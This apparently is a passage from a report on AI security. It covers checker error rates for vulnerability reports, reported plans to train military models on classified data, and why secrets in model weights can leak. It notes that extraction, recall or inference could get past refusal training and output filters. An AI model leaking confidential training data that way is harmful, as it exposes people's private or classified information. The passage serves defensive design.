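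When real cases are rare, reducing false passes helps more than catching the last few real ones. If 100 of 10,000 reports are real, and a checker catches 90% of the real ones but also passes 5% of the false ones, about 15% of the reports it passes will be real. Catching all the real ones would raise that share only to 17%, while passing only 1% of the false ones would raise it to 48%. Requiring a reproducer should reduce false passes, because a report about imaginary behaviour will rarely come with a program that triggers it.

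A second checker can also help if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it has the same error rates and its mistakes are fully independent, 81 real reports and about 25 false ones would remain, so 77% would be real. But if both checkers are language models and the second accepts half of the false reports that the first accepted, about 248 false reports would remain and only 25% of the remaining reports would be real. In either case, the two checks would reject 19 real vulnerabilities. The project has to decide whether missing those is worse than reading several hundred false reports.

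### Models trained on secrets

Checking an answer after the model has given it is too late if the answer contains secret information. This matters more as governments and companies consider training models on confidential data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, the US Department of War wants companies such as OpenAI and xAI to train models on classified military information. Until now such models could read classified documents but could not be trained on them. The training would take place in accredited data centres, the department would keep ownership of the data, and company employees would need a security clearance for access. Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data* adds that the resulting models would be separate versions for military use. Both articles rely on reporting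 by *MIT Technology Review*, so they describe a reported plan and not an announced programme.

Documents that a model reads in its prompt need different controls from documents it learns from in training. When a system retrieves documents, it can check the user's clearance before adding a file to the prompt. An officer cleared only for supply records gets answers from those records, and the system never opens the intelligence files. If the officer loses that clearance, the system stops retrieving supply records for them.

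Once a model is trained, an administrator can't restrict access to what it learned from one file, because the weights don't store each document separately with a label that says who may read it. If Tarnbeck trained a model on its service manuals and payroll, then let dealers ask it about pumps, a dealer might learn an employee's salary through extraction, recall or inference. Neither refusal training nor an output filter would reliably prevent that.

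A leak that is unlikely in any one answer can become likely over all the answers an organization receives. If the model has a one-in-10,000 chance of revealing a particular salary in an answer, there is a 63% chance that it will have revealed the figure at least once after 10,000 answers. An attacker who copied the weights could make far more attempts without being noticed.

The safe rule is therefore to treat the model as being as sensitive as the most sensitive document in its training data, and to let people use it only if they are cleared to read all of that data. For classified material, even this may not be enough. Two people with the same level of clearance can have permission to see different files, and a model trained on both sets would let them get around that restriction. It might also infer something from the combined files that is more sensitive than any one of them.

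An organization can avoid much of this by training separate models for separate groups, though each model would learn from less data. It can also keep secrets out of training and store them in a database that checks permissions, as *Deep Ignorance* proposed for hazardous biology. The organization can then correct or delete documents in the database. The prompts, stored conversations and search index still need protection because they contain the secret text.

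False answers are also harder to catch in classified work. Kyiv Post's *Pentagon Pushes AI Firms to Expand Tools to Classified Networks* reports researchers' warnings that made-up output could pose significant risks in this work, which includes mission planning and choosing targets for weapons. An analyst who gets a claim from a model's weights has no document to compare it with and can't search the public web for confirmation. A colleague who knows the truth may not be allowed to say whether the claim is right, because correcting a false secret can reveal the real one. A system that retrieves documents at least lets a cleared analyst read the original before acting on the answer.
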